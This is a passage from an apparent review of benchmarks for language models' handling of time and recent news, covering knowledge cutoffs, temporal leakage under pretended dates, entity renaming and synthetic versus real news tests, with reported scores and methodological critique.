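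An answer can change between the date of the article and the date of the question. One question dated 18 April 2020 asks how much British firms had received in emergency loans "as of Sunday, April 12", the date of the article. Without that phrase, the stored answer of £800 million could have been out of date. Systems could also search articles published after the question date, up to the end of that quarter, so a system answering a January question could use news from March.

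Liška and colleagues avoided contamination by training their own models, some on articles through 2019 and others on articles through 2020. Adding the new articles to the search index helped the older models, but they still did worse than retrained models with the same index. Knowing about recent events evidently helps a model use articles about them.

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, which keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers. Some questions concern facts that change quickly, and others contain false premises. Testers can ask models released years apart the same questions, although a model that has learned the recent answers has an advantage.

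### Two demonstrations of ageing

In the NeoQA paper, Glockner and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on RealTimeQA without giving it any documents. They added later quizzes from the same news outlets, for a total of 2,208 questions from June 2022 to September 2024. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although its stated training cutoff was December 2023. Even on the latest news, it did better than the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the options. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may also have varied in difficulty, so memory may not explain the whole decline.

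Uddin and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of GPT-4, one with a training cutoff of September 2021 and the other with a cutoff of December 2023. They took 150 questions each from RealTimeQA, FreshQA and a third benchmark, TAQA, with the answers that were correct in 2023. Neither version received any documents. The newer version answered between 2 and 2.8 times as many questions correctly. OpenAI has not published how the two versions differ, so improvements other than the later cutoff may have contributed, but better reasoning alone would rarely let a model work out who won an election or a match.

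Anyone using these benchmarks to test web search in 2024 would therefore have credited the newer model for answers it already knew. RealTimeQA stopped adding questions in January 2024, so later models may have learned all its answers.

### New questions every quarter

Writing questions by hand is hard to keep up, so Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, automated most of the work. They take major events from Wikipedia's daily news summaries and collect an average of five articles about each. GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires more than one of the articles, along with its answer, then answers the question again from the same articles. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers match. One researcher then checked questions that had passed all the automatic tests, rejecting about 15%, until 200 were approved. The test questions in the first release are about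 events in November and December 2025. The release cost about $700, and the researchers have promised a new one every quarter.

They then gave several models these 200 questions and the latest version of FreshQA, without internet access.

| Model | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA, all questions | FreshQA, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 74.3% | 46.8% |
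| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 65.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 70.8% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.0% | 61.0% | 40.9% |

Models can still answer most FreshQA questions without searching the web, even though the benchmark's answers are updated. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many of the answers change slowly and predictably. Models also answer some LiveNewsBench questions correctly by guessing. Asked which American agency attacked a dock in Venezuela, several models correctly inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that it was responsible.

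GPT-5.2 rose to 74.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 82.0% when allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question. When each model used its developer's own search service instead, GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% and Claude fell to 40.0%, so the score depends heavily on the search software as well as the model.

LiveNewsBench tests recent facts rather than changing ones, because its instructions for writing questions exclude any whose answer may change. A model could therefore do well on it without having to choose between a current value and an outdated one. Zhang and colleagues are working on a separate set of questions whose answers change as events unfold.

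### Estimating a training cutoff

*LLMLagBench* estimates when a model's knowledge goes out of date. As of October 2025, it had 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week, and the researchers had checked by hand that nobody could have reliably answered them before the event. A model answers all the questions without documents, and another model marks each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score drops suddenly, which suggests that the training data ends or becomes sparser there.

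xAI's Grok-4 had drops in November 2024 and at the start of January 2025, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. When the researchers asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, its answer was a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a single drop in September 2023, most of a year before its stated cutoff, and its answer when asked was September 2021. Testers should therefore not rely on a model's answer about its own cutoff.

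Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice. It averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The researchers suggest that the drops may reflect different stages of training. But five models from four companies, including Mistral and Google, had their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on RealTimeQA fell at about the same time. Separate companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same two weeks. They may instead have used web collections that contain less news from after that point. Harder questions are a less likely cause, because Grok-4's score did not drop then.

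Refusals make the estimates less certain, because a developer may train a model to decline questions about recent events even if it could answer them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024, so the drop at that point could come from a lack of knowledge, training to decline, or both.

### Comparing scores from different months

Regularly writing new questions keeps the answers out of the models' training data, but it makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a search system scores 80% on one quarter's questions and its successor scores 76% on the next quarter's. The successor may be worse, or the news may have been harder to find that quarter. Running both systems on the newest questions would show which, but only while the older system is still available. A fixed set of questions avoids this problem, but newer models increasingly answer them from memory.

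Even the same system can score differently on the same questions at different times. Kasai and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy with Google search held up for about 24 hours after they posted the questions, then fell substantially as the search results shifted to later news.

A tester might give a new system old questions and limit its searches to pages from that period. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method with 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. They set Google to return only pages from before the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

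Most of this leakage came from ordinary features of web pages. A missile test database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023 because its owners had kept updating it. A 2016 news article appeared beside a list of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. Some pages had the wrong date. Others revealed an outcome by omission, such as a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

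El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions, using gpt-oss-120b as the forecaster. They report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with no pages, 0.24 with pages free of later information, and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at the outcome or revealed it. The pages therefore seemed to help only when they leaked later information. The researchers chose questions for which the search had turned up the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

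One recommendation is to use copies of web pages saved at the time. This keeps later information out of the documents, but a model trained since then may still remember the outcome. The tester can then only ask the model to answer as if it did not know the outcome.

### Answering as if the outcome were unknown

An investor who wants to know whether a model could have predicted share prices in 2022 might tell it to assume that today is 1 September 2022. If the model uses information about 2023 from its training data, its predictions will look far better than they would have been at the time.

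*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines temporal leakage as using information from after a cutoff to answer a question that explicitly limits the model to what was available before it. An answer counts as leakage only if it depends on the later information. Having that information in memory does not count, and neither does correctly forecasting an event from what was available before the cutoff.

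For questions about a single event, the researchers first ask the model without any cutoff and leave out the item if it does not recall the outcome. Otherwise, a model with no memory of an event would seem very good at ignoring it. The tested models recalled 79% to 87% of the event dates and 53% to 88% of the share prices.

ExAnte has four tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | What counts as leakage |
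|---|---|---|
| Share prices (1,757 items) | Predict a large technology company's share price a year ahead | A prediction within 3% of the real price |
| Event dates (304) | Give the exact date of an unpredictable event that happened after the cutoff | The correct date |
| Wikipedia facts (630) | State five facts about a topic | A fact that is in the latest version of the page but not in the version from the time of the cutoff |
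| Research papers (98) | List notable papers published in the year of the cutoff | A paper that first appeared on or after the cutoff |

Researchers told GPT-4o to assume that the date was 11 January 2012 and asked when the cruise ship Costa Concordia had run aground. It gave the actual date, 13 January, but that was two days after the assumed date, so it should have answered "I don't know."

Liu and colleagues tried five ways of prompting. The simplest gave only the date as context. The second added an instruction not to use later information, the third asked the model to think step by step, and the fourth included a worked example. In the fifth, self-verification, the model answered, then had to say whether it had used later information and revise its answer if it had.

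### Leakage under each prompt

The table shows the percentage of responses that leaked. For Wikipedia facts and research papers, a response counts as leaked if any item in it leaks. The event-date results use a pretended cutoff seven days before the event.

| Task and model | Date only | Instruction | Step by step | Worked example | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, GPT-4o | 87 | 7 | 5 | 70 | 5 |
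| Share prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87 | 44 | 80 | 70 | 26 |
| Share prices, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Event dates, GPT-4o | 67 | 38 | 60 | 40 | 34 |
| Event dates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 27 | 69 | 43 | 3 |
| Event dates, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 98 | 97 | 94 | 20 |
| Wikipedia facts, GPT-4o | 13 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Wikipedia facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Wikipedia facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
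| Research papers, GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Research papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 81 | 86 | 81 | 40 |
| Research papers, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 77 | 73 | 81 | 39 |

No prompt prevented leakage on every task. A plain instruction nearly eliminated GPT-4o's leakage on share prices but did not reduce it in its lists of papers. Leakage on event dates was more common when the cutoff was closer to the event. With only the date in the prompt, GPT-4o leaked 67% of the time when the cutoff was a week before the event, 34% at a month, and 12% at a year. Liu and colleagues suggest that models cannot place events in time precisely enough to tell whether they happened before or after a nearby cutoff.

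Some of the low leakage rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o avoided leaking partly by giving useless predictions. When it was told not to use later information, its predicted share prices differed from human analysts' forecasts by an average of $491, compared with $72 when it was given only the date. A forecast made without later information will also sometimes land within 3% of the real price, so rates of 5% to 7% may consist largely of lucky guesses.

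The Wikipedia figures may not measure whether models obey a cutoff. In the paper's appendix, only the instruction and self-verification prompts for this task set a cutoff for the requested topic. The others just ask for five facts. If the researchers used that wording, the rates of 12% to 23% under the prompts without a cutoff show how often a model happens to mention something recent, and adding a cutoff barely changed them.

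Lists of papers leak often partly because each one contains several titles, any of which can leak. When each title is counted separately, 34% to 42% of the papers GPT-4o listed came from after the cutoff. But the cutoffs fell around the middle of the year, so the share would be about 50% if the cutoffs had no effect.

Self-verification worked best overall, but it depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. One list with a cutoff of 1 July 2018 included BERT, an influential paper that appeared that October, but the model replied that there was no leakage. In 294 attempts on this task, GPT-4o reported a leak only 44 times, although about 80% of its lists contained one. Sometimes the model revised an answer and leaked again. For example, with a cutoff at the end of 2011, it replaced a statement that Facebook had gone public in May 2012 with one about how much money the sale had raised.

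The event-date questions also reveal that the events happened, which nobody could have known on the pretended date. A model asked when a ship ran aground might reasonably treat the question as evidence that this has already happened. Asking whether any large cruise ship will run aground that year would avoid this problem, but the answer would be much easier to guess.

### Facts, meanings and consequences

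*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses three test sets to show where models fail when told to pretend their knowledge ends at an earlier date. The factual set has 675 questions, such as who is president of the United States, with a cutoff in 2022. The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have changed meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock rather than a video app. The counterfactual set has 689 questions about the consequences of later events. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

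GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B averaged success rates of 82.5% on the factual set, 70.0% on the semantic set and 19.2% on the counterfactual set. A success meant that adding the cutoff changed the model's choice between two answers, or moved its definition closer to the old meaning. The second criterion is lenient because a definition could move slightly towards the old meaning and still describe the app.

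The high factual score is also weak evidence that a model can ignore what it learned in training. To name the president as of 2022, a model only has to treat the cutoff as the date in the question and recall who was president that year, without suppressing anything. The Olympics question gives a date of 2018 but concerns a later event, so the model has to detect that the answer it remembers depends on a pandemic that had not yet begun.

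Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Reasoning made no consistent difference on the other two sets. The researchers conclude that the counterfactual questions depend on working out causes, which fits the results. But even DeepSeek-R1, choosing between only two answers, gave the later outcome more than a quarter of the time.

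### Training a model to recognise leaks

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, tested some newer models on ExAnte's event dates and Wikipedia facts, and tried to reduce leakage through training. They argue that ordinary training on correct answers suits this task poorly, because the same answer can be allowed under one cutoff and forbidden under another. They instead give the model a question, a cutoff and a possible answer, and train it to explain whether the answer uses information from after the cutoff and then give a verdict. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations and verdicts for the training data.

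At test time, the trained model answers without a separate checking step. Ding and colleagues hope that learning to judge answers also makes the model better at giving them. The table shows leakage in percent, grouped by how long the cutoff came before the event.

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
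| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.8 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to judge answers | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.4 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained to judge answers | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 |

Three leading models from early 2026 still leaked nearly half the time when the event was a day away. On Wikipedia facts, they leaked about as often as models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published leakage rates for the stronger models released later that year.

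The near-zero leakage rates after training could come from a model learning to decline every event-date question, since all of these questions ask about events after the cutoff and declining is always right. Adding events from just before the cutoff, which the model should date correctly, would test for this. The Wikipedia task is better evidence because the model has to produce facts. On that task, leakage fell by 8 and 12 points in the two models while accuracy rose by about 4 points in each, so the training did more than make them decline.

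Ding and colleagues also found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that a cutoff placed before the question worked better than one placed after it. They see this as a sign that models respond to how the prompt is written without checking each fact against the date. Testers who use pretended cutoffs should therefore state the restriction explicitly, put it first and report the exact wording.

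### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

Pretended cutoffs may fail partly because models have no single, consistent record of the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year a model states with the year at which its verbs change tense. They found that the model learns the tense pattern from the bulk of its training text, but learns to state a particular year during the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions. The two also appear to depend on different internal processes.

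A prompt that states a new year can therefore change the year a model gives without changing its verbs to match, though the size of the gap varied between models. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both gave the stated year every time. The 27B model's verbs switched at the right year for 53% of the target years, the best result of any model, while the 9B model's did so for only 1%.

Editing a model's weights directly had the same limitation. One kind of edit moved the stated year and another moved the tense pattern to within six years of the target, but neither moved both.

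This fits the finding that a model can accept a pretended date and still leak later knowledge. But it doesn't prove a connection, because van Adrichem and colleagues did not measure leakage. Someone would have to test whether models whose verbs follow a new date more closely also leak less.

### Why invented events cannot measure this

Later events in the port story are easy to withhold. If the record stops on 5 June 2031, a model has no way to tell that Tarn takes over a week later. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model can disregard later events it has memorized. ExAnte's preliminary check would exclude every question about the port, as it would every question in NeoQA.

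Adding later reports to the prompt and telling the model to disregard them is a useful test, but disregarding facts remembered from training is a different skill. The reports are dated, and the model can look back at them. Facts remembered from training often have no date, so the model may not identify them as too recent to use. Renaming the people in a real event doesn't test this skill either, because renaming is meant to stop the model from connecting the story with what it remembers.

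A tester could instead train a model on the port story first. After learning all the reports up to September 2031, the model would have to pass the memory check by naming Tarn as the person in charge on 1 July. The tester would then tell it to use only information from before 5 June and ask who would be running the port on 1 July. "Reyl, unless something changes" would be a good answer, and "Tarn" would be a leak. Because the tester wrote every event, they would know exactly when each fact became known. But the result would apply only to the specially trained model, whose memory of a few invented reports may differ from its memory of events that thousands of articles covered. To find out how far a model already in use can set aside what it knows, a tester needs questions about real events from before its training cutoff, which are the same questions that have become too old for testing search.

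## How far results on invented events carry over to real ones

People who use a language model to follow the news care about real ports and real directors. A good score on questions about Reyl and Tarn is useful to them only if the model would do about as well on a real case. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. The model has never seen the invented events.
2. Its correct answers must therefore come from the articles in the prompt.
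3. The score therefore measures how well the model reasons about time.
4. A model that scores well will therefore also do well on real news.

The argument gets weaker with each step.

### Guessing without any articles

Models seem unable to answer questions about invented facts from memory. Gu and colleagues asked six models 1,200 questions about linked facts, once with real names and once with invented ones, without giving them any documents. The models scored about 20 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answer when the names were real, and almost zero when they were invented.

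Those models had to write their own answers. When a test lists options, a model may pick the right one without knowing anything about the event. To check for this, Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a random sample of NeoQA's questions without the articles. They removed the option to deflect, leaving four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model got 24.4% of time-span questions right, no better than chance, but 53.6% of multi-hop questions. Judging by the percentages, the sample probably had 250 questions of each type. The margin of error would then be about 6 points, which is too small for luck to explain the multi-hop result.

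Glockner and colleagues read questions that GPT-4 Turbo had guessed correctly and found no obvious clues to the answers. They suspect that the correct guesses result from how the benchmark was made. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-4 Turbo, which comes from the same company, probably assigns high probability to similar phrases. It may therefore tend to choose the answer that GPT-4o would most naturally have written. This would not help with time-span questions, because habits of phrasing do not make 23 days more likely than 31. General knowledge may also help. For example, a food blogger who has exposed a sourcing scandal is more likely to find a certification programme too weak than too strict.

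Zhang and colleagues also removed the documents from 402 NeoQA questions, but kept the option to deflect. Their results look quite different.

| Model | Correct | Deflected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 1.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 61.4% |

They conclude that the models rely on the documents and not on memory. This is probably true, but we can't tell how well a model that always deflects could have guessed. The last row is more informative because Qwen2.5 7B attempted some questions, at most 155, and got 60 right, or about 39%. Picking at random from the six remaining options would give 17%. The model may have attempted only the questions that were easiest to guess. Still, it comes from a different company than GPT-4o, so similarity between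 the models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The format could therefore account for most of the difference between the two experiments, but the models and questions also differed. GPT-4 Turbo is much larger than the models in the table, and Zhang and colleagues used only questions that need exactly two articles. Running GPT-4 Turbo with the option to deflect, and the smaller models without it, would show how much the format matters.

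Guessing can also change which type of question looks harder. With complete articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 88% of multi-hop questions and 84% of time-span questions. If it worked out some answers from the articles and guessed the rest as successfully as it did without them, it worked out about 74% of the multi-hop answers and 79% of the time-span answers, which would make multi-hop questions the harder type. These figures are only illustrative, because the main test has seven options and allows deflection. Testers should still publish the result of a run without articles next to the main score, since the run takes little work.

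### Chelsea's coaches and their codes

Even when a model does use the text, knowledge of the real world may help it. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a dated list of Chelsea's head coaches. Graham Potter left in April 2023, Frank Lampard returned from April to June, and Mauricio Pochettino started in July. When they asked who came before Pochettino, Google's Gemini Advanced correctly answered Lampard. They then replaced the club's name with "a club" and the coaches' names with codes, so Lampard became E2, Potter E4 and Pochettino E5. Gemini now wrongly answered that E5's predecessor was E4.

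Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on its memory of Chelsea. But this is a single query, and the codes run from E1 to E5 in the order in which the coaches first took charge, so a model could infer from the numbers that E4 comes just before E5. The list also has E4 on the line below E5. A fairer version would use unordered codes, as the benchmark does.

Replacement names can affect other judgements about time. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rated similarity at different distances in time. The researchers replaced the events in a timeline first with numbered labels and then with the names of rare animals. Qwen3-30B's ratings followed similar patterns in both versions at distances within 50 years but diverged at greater distances.

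### Swapping names in older benchmarks

Uddin and colleagues ran a larger experiment before building their delivery plans. They tested GPT-4 on questions about real people from three older benchmarks, where each question had a relevant Wikipedia text. One example question was where Leo Messi played in 2010. There were four conditions. In the first three, the model received no text, the original text, or a text in which "FC Aftermath" replaced FC Barcelona as the answer. In the fourth, "Teo Tsiuri" also replaced Messi in both the text and the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 150 questions in each row.

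| Questions | No text | Original text | Changed answers | Changed answers and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, easy | 44 | 74 | 52 | 46 |
| TimeQA, hard | 39 | 71 | 56 | 37 |
| TempReason, events and dates | 40 | 66 | 28 | 32 |
| TempReason, events and other events | 35 | 69 | 40 | 37 |
| MenatQA, changed time ranges | 39 | 80 | 53 | 41 |
| MenatQA, changed order | 35 | 75 | 57 | 43 |

Uddin and colleagues point out that the scores in the last column are close to those without any text, and take this as a sign that GPT-4 answers from memory instead of reasoning about the text. But GPT-4 has no memory of Teo Tsiuri, so it would have scored close to zero in the last column from memory alone. It must have found most of its correct answers by reading, so the similarity between 44% and 46% is probably a coincidence.

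The average over the six rows fell from about 73% with the original text to 39% with the fully changed one. Some of this drop probably occurred because the models could no longer rely on facts learned in training, as Uddin and colleagues believe. With the original text, a model that misses the relevant sentence can still use its training to answer that Messi played for Barcelona.

Conflict between the text and facts memorized in training is another possible cause, but it fits only part of the results. When the text names FC Aftermath and the question still names Messi, GPT-4 may answer Barcelona from those memorized facts, which counts as wrong. Replacing Messi with an unknown player should mostly remove this conflict and raise the scores, but the average fell further, from 48% to 39%, and only one row improved.

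That further drop makes clumsy replacement a likely cause. The program replaced only exact matches of a name. Wikipedia articles usually give a person's full name once and then use the surname, so a text that introduces Teo Tsiuri could go on to describe what Messi did next. A careful reader would not know they were the same person. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that some texts became inconsistent, but say a manual check found the number negligible. It would help to know how many of the changed questions people could answer.

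*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing names had unpredictable effects in tests on GPT-4o mini. Removing names sometimes hid information the model needed, sometimes led to mistakes in questions involving numbers, and sometimes raised the score by coincidence. Some scores changed even when the procedure had not replaced anything, so part of the difference between two versions can be random variation.

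### Renaming with more care

Gu and colleagues replaced names more carefully. They made related names match, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They moved all dates by the same number of years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them. They also had a model write each document with the invented names and then convert it to the real ones, which keeps facts the model has memorized about the real people out of the text.

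In one condition, models received ten documents, including all those they needed, and scored at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the documents. In MemoReason, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about 3 points worse on fictitious texts. Neither experiment used news, but both suggest that careful renaming makes little difference to a recent model when the evidence is in the prompt. GPT-4's drop of 33 points therefore probably reflects the replacement method and the model's age as well as memory.

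Fatemi and colleagues object to renaming for two other reasons. A model might recognise the original people from the surrounding facts, and a replacement name could belong to a real person, which would make the text false. To catch recognisable cases, Gu and colleagues told a model that each document described something real under a false name, asked it to guess what, and removed every document it identified. This check is stricter than an ordinary test, in which the model isn't told that the names are false.

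### Right name, wrong dates

A model can also give the correct answer without knowing when it became correct. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores for eight models on questions about current facts. When an answer counted only if the model also gave the right date, scores on the Wikipedia questions fell by 21.7% on average. Those models answered from memory, but the same can happen with an invented record. A model might name Tarn as the person in charge on 1 July because "Tarn" is the most prominent name in the June reports. Asking when Tarn took charge would make such a lucky answer easier to detect.

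Many questions about invented events hardly test reasoning about time. NeoQA's multi-hop questions mostly require connecting two facts about a person, and scores on *Test of Time* depend heavily on how many facts a model has to search. Connecting facts and searching through them are both useful for reading the news, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the model can also handle dates.

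### What real news adds

NeoQA's articles about an event all draw on the same outline, so they are not meant to contradict each other. It is also hard to measure how natural they sound, because there are no real articles about the same fictional people to compare them with.

Real coverage is messier in several ways, each of which would change what counts as a good answer about the port:

- **Contradictory reports.** The port authority dates Reyl's suspension to 10 June, but the dockers' union says it took effect a day earlier. If no later report settles the matter, a good answer gives both dates and their sources.
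- **Corrections.** A newspaper names the wrong person as acting director and corrects the name two days later, which changes the answer for the earlier days too.
- **Vague dates.** An article mentions that Tarn took over "late last week". The model needs the publication date, and even then may only be able to narrow the answer down to two or three days.
- **Late disclosure.** An inquiry reveals in 2033 that Tarn had been making the decisions since May 2031. Someone then has to decide whether "running the port" means holding the post or doing the work.

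A tester can write all of these into a synthetic timeline, so their absence from NeoQA is a design choice. Deciding how often they should occur is harder. If one invented report in ten contains a mistake, the score depends on that proportion, and only a count of errors in real news would show whether it is realistic. Real news may be easier in one respect, because journalists often repeat the background to a story, and a reader who misses one article can find the same fact in the next.

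Tests that use real facts may also leave out the cases that make changing facts difficult. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) uses 8,746 records of changed facts from Wikidata, where some dates are missing or imprecise. It excludes posts that several people hold at once and changes that involved a caretaker or interim holder, so Tarn, as acting director, would not have appeared in it.

Tests with invented events also cannot reveal whether a model tends to drift back to the present, giving an answer that is true today but wrong for the period in question. This was the most common error in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models stay with the intended period over several related questions about real facts. A model cannot make this error about an invented port because it remembers no present-day facts about the port.

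In the same study, the researchers paraphrased 10,000 of their templated question sequences. The overall results stayed broadly similar, although some models drifted more often. Repetitive questions are therefore not enough reason to dismiss a result.

### Real news and long conversations

*TIME* allows a comparison between tidy facts and messier sources. It has 38,522 questions in eleven categories, based on Wikidata facts, real news and long conversations. The larger models answered only a 943-question subset that people had checked. The table shows percentage scores for two of these models, with a range for news that covers three ways of searching for articles.

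| Task and model | Wikidata facts | News | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two events came first, GPT-4o | 90 | 43–53 | 77 |
| Which of two events came first, o3-mini | 93 | 60–63 | 87 |
| Which of two periods was longer, GPT-4o | 68 | 33–43 | 40 |
| Which of two periods was longer, o3-mini | 93 | 57–63 | 57 |
| Sort several events, GPT-4o | 20 | 14–24 | 0 |
| Sort several events, o3-mini | 33 | 24–28 | 10 |

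Both models did much worse at comparing two events from the news than at comparing two from Wikidata. The researchers suggest that news about a complicated event mentions many similar but imprecise times, which are easy to confuse. In conversations, people use phrases such as "last Saturday", and the model has to work out the date from when the conversation took place. If these explanations are right, a test that uses only neatly dated records will overestimate how well a model handles news and conversations.

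But search may have caused some of the drop. Coverage of each news event averages more than 500,000 tokens, so the models received only the three articles that a search program ranked highest. If an essential article was missing, better reasoning would not have helped. NeoQA avoids this problem by supplying every article up to the question date. The news in *TIME* is also old enough for models to remember some of it, which could have raised their scores.

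The subset is also small, with only about 30 questions for each category and source. The paper attributes GPT-4o's drop from 24% to 14% on sorting news events to the search method, but that is a drop from 7 correct lists to 4, out of 29. Each list has three events, so a random order would be right one time in six. The low sorting scores are more convincing than the drop because smaller models also scored low on the full set, with none above 28%.

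The table leaves out questions about duration because the scores are hard to reconcile. Qwen2.5 32B scored between 79% and 87% on these questions in the full news set, while GPT-4o scored between 11% and 20% in the checked subset. Such a large lead for the smaller model suggests that the two sets differ in their questions or answer formats.

### Do the same models come out on top?

Even if every model scores lower on real news, a synthetic test could still be a good way to choose between models, as long as the best model on invented news is also the best on real news. No published study appears to have tested this by running the same models on matched timelines of real and invented news.

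Zhang and colleagues come fairly close, since they tested five models on both NeoQA and MuSiQue, which uses real Wikipedia articles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models received only the two articles they needed.

| Model | NeoQA (invented) | MuSiQue (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.9 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4 | 40.5 |
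| Ministral 8B | 63.2 | 37.4 |

Four of the models rank in the same order on both tests. Qwen2.5 7B is third on NeoQA but last on MuSiQue, by a wide margin. The format may partly explain this, because NeoQA is multiple choice, while MuSiQue requires a written answer that exactly matches the stored one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that more lenient marking would add 8 to 15 points on MuSiQue, but even 15 points would leave this model last.

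The rank correlation between NeoQA and MuSiQue is 0.7, where 1 means identical order. With only five models, two random orders would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. The NeoQA scores are also so close together that a different sample of questions might change their order. The two rankings may agree well enough to be useful, but this evidence is far from enough to show it. MuSiQue also isn't a news benchmark, and few of its questions are likely to depend on when a fact was true.

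Rankings can also depend on how answers are scored. Abbood and colleagues combined questions from *Test of Time* with questions about real Wikipedia tables. One of their measures divides the size of an error by how far the right answers typically lie from their average, so an error counts for more when the right answers are close together. Models trained on synthetic data ranked lower on this measure than on exact matches. Such models may be good at producing the expected answer but worse at distinguishing plausible answers from implausible ones.

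### Real events in disguise

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran and a dispute over tariffs. The researchers replaced all names and moved the dates of each event by up to 180 days. Three models then tried to identify the original event, and the researchers revised or rejected any timeline that remained recognisable. The tested models read the story up to a certain date and predicted what would happen next.

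Restoring the real names and dates raised the score for predicted probabilities by only 1.0 point out of 100 on average. This suggests a disguised story can be a good substitute for the original. But restoring them would also make little difference if the models had never learned the outcomes. Predicting the next event is also a different task from establishing what has already happened.

The choice of story mattered much more. The models also predicted the dates of future events, a task where always guessing the middle of the possible period scores about 50. GPT-5.5 beat Kimi K2.5 by 21.4 points on the tariff dispute, but lost to it by 3.8 points on a dispute at a university library in Wuhan. A tester who used only the library story would have ranked these two models in the opposite order from the average over all five stories. NeoQA's test set has 12 timelines, so some of the differences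 between models' scores on it may also depend on which stories GPT-4o wrote. Testers should therefore report a score for each timeline.

### When the system has to search

Invented names make a larger difference when a system has to find the documents itself. Gu and colleagues tested a search program that uses a language model to index the documents. The program found fewer of the needed documents when the names were invented, although the documents were otherwise the same.

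Compared with using no documents, a single search increased the advantage of real names by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced it from the same baseline by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. Familiar names evidently help models find documents as well as remember answers.

Models can also use what they already know about real names as a shortcut, which they can't do with invented ones. In another task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. When the names were real and the models could see only the links, 48% of GPT-5 mini's steps and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's mentioned something the model had not yet seen on any page. For instance, one model reasoned that a page about Ghent would probably lead to Brussels because both are in Belgium.

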